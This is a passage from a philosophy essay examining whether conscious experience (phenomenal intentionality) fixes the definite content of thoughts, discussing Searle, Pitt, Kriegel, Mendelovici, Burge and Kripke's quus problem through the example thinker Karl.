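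This seems right about much of neuroscience, and it explains why the frog's neurons can represent food in one study and small dark moving things in another. But Egan's mathematical functions have the same problem as the threshold unit, because someone has to decide which physical states stand for which numbers. Her view is also harder to accept about Karl's conscious thoughts. A gloss exists because scientists have interests and write sentences with meanings. If the content of their thoughts is also a gloss, someone has to supply that one too. Egan could limit her claim to what science needs from content, but that would leave open whether Karl has definite thoughts.

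### Content from conscious experience

Karl might say that he needs no interpretation, because he knows what he is thinking. Some philosophers agree, because they think his experience determines the content of his thoughts. They call content determined in this way phenomenal intentionality.

John Searle argued against Quine in 1987 that he knows in his own case that he means rabbits by "rabbit" and not parts of rabbits, so a theory on which the two do not differ leaves something out. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he added that people always think of things under some aspect. Someone can want water without wanting H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Searle held that facts about behaviour and neurons could never by themselves determine the aspect, and that unconscious states have an aspect only because they could become conscious.

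Terence Horgan and John Tienson (2002) give the example of "Visiting relatives can be boring", which seems different to us when we take it to be about going to see relatives than when we take it to be about relatives who come to stay. They say that thinking that rabbits have tails also feels different from thinking the corresponding thought about collections of rabbit parts. If these differences in experience are differences in content, Karl's thought can have one definite content even when another content is equivalent to it.

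On this view, premise 3 is true and premise 4 is false, at least if Karl's experience is a property of his brain. In that case, some intrinsic property fits p but not q, though we might not recognize it from a physical description. If his experience is not a physical property, the argument's conclusion stands, which Ross accepted for other reasons.

David Pitt gave the best-known argument for the view in 2004:

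1. Without inferring it from anything else, Karl can tell which thought he is consciously having.
2. He could do this only if each thought had its own kind of experience, different from that of every other thought.
3. So each conscious thought has its own kind of experience, which makes it the thought it is.

Other defenders, such as Uriah Kriegel, claim less. His *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) argues that only conscious experience has original content, and that an unconscious state has a content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe it. His theory therefore needs something like Lewis's principles to determine the content of most of Karl's beliefs.

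Angela Mendelovici argues in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018) that even conscious thoughts have much less phenomenal content than we ascribe to them. When Karl thinks about democracy, very little may be present to his mind. The rest of the content derives from Karl himself, because he is disposed to take what is present to stand for something richer. This is more plausible than a whole definition flashing through his mind. But Kripke's sceptic attacked the appeal to dispositions, so the problem of quus returns for all the content that experience doesn't supply.

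### "A or B" and "B or A"

Many people would notice a difference between these two thoughts because they would hear the words in their heads in a different order. But Pitt needs an experience that belongs to the thought itself, and inner speech is not enough, since people can have the same thought in different words.

There is some evidence of thought without words. Christopher Heavey and Russell Hurlburt (2008) gave 30 students beepers and asked what they had been experiencing just before each beep. In about 22% of the samples, the students described thinking something definite without words, images or other symbols. But these reports don't show that such thoughts have a definite logical form. A student who was wondering whether to take the bus or walk may not have had the two options in any order.

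If "A or B" and "B or A" differ in experience apart from the words, the theory counts them as two thoughts, which few people would accept. If they don't differ, the theory can treat them as one thought, but it has to explain why "if A then B" and "not A, or B" are two. "Not A, or B" does seem harder to grasp, but that may be a feeling of effort, which would depend on how the brain processes the thought and not on what the thought is about.

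Quus is a still harder case. Horgan and George Graham have argued, against sceptics such as Quine and Kripke, that experience makes thoughts definite. But Karl's experience of thinking "plus" lasts only a moment, and plus and quus may differ only for numbers he will never consider. Kripke's sceptic had already rejected feelings and images as an answer. Defenders reply that the experience of thinking "plus" is neither a feeling nor an image, and that it is by nature about addition. This reply doesn't explain how an experience could have such a nature. Primitivists about meaning likewise assert that thoughts have meanings without explaining how they could.

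### Which networks would have such experiences

Phenomenal intentionality by itself doesn't specify which physical systems are conscious, so a defender also needs a theory of consciousness. These theories conflict. Under integrated information theory, for instance, no network without feedback has experience, while under some other theories, whether a system has experience depends on what it does with its information.

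Even a correct theory of consciousness might not be enough to determine a state's content. If we knew that a brain containing our threshold unit was conscious, we would still need to know whether its state was the experience of thinking "and" or of thinking "or", and the physical facts about the unit fit both. A law could link the state to one of these experiences, but nobody has proposed one precise enough to determine which.

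Williams rejects the idea that experience has content of its own. He imagines a copy of Sally that forms by chance, like Swampman. He supposes that the copy would have Sally's experience of seeing a tomato, but says that this experience would not represent anything, because none of the copy's states would have a function. He admits that he finds this hard to believe and that he has no theory of experience. His answer is consistent, but it faces the same difficulty as the other teleological replies about Swampman.

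### Knowing what one is thinking

Pitt's second premise is open to doubt, because there may be other ways to know one's thoughts. Tyler Burge pointed out in 1988 that if Karl thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", then in doing so he thinks that water is wet. His thought about himself contains the thought it describes, so it can't describe the wrong one. This holds whether the content of "water" depends on experience, history or natural properties. Joseph Levine has suggested that a reliable inner mechanism could also give people this knowledge without any special experience.

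Pitt could answer that Karl seems to recognize his thoughts, as he recognizes a colour or a pain, and not just describe them correctly. Some conscious thoughts may well be like this. But Pitt would need a further argument to show that Karl distinguishes "if A then B" from every equivalent thought, and not only from most other thoughts he might have had.

Burge's point also weakens the evidence for premise 1. Suppose that nothing settles whether Karl's thought is p or q. When he thinks "I am thinking this", the content of "this" is unsettled in the same way, so what he thinks about himself is still correct. Similarly, "by 'rabbit' I mean rabbits" is true on Putnam's twisted readings, which change the reference of both words together. Searle would say that he knows what he means directly, not because a sentence is true. He may be right, but someone whose thoughts were indefinite between equivalents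 would say this with the same confidence.
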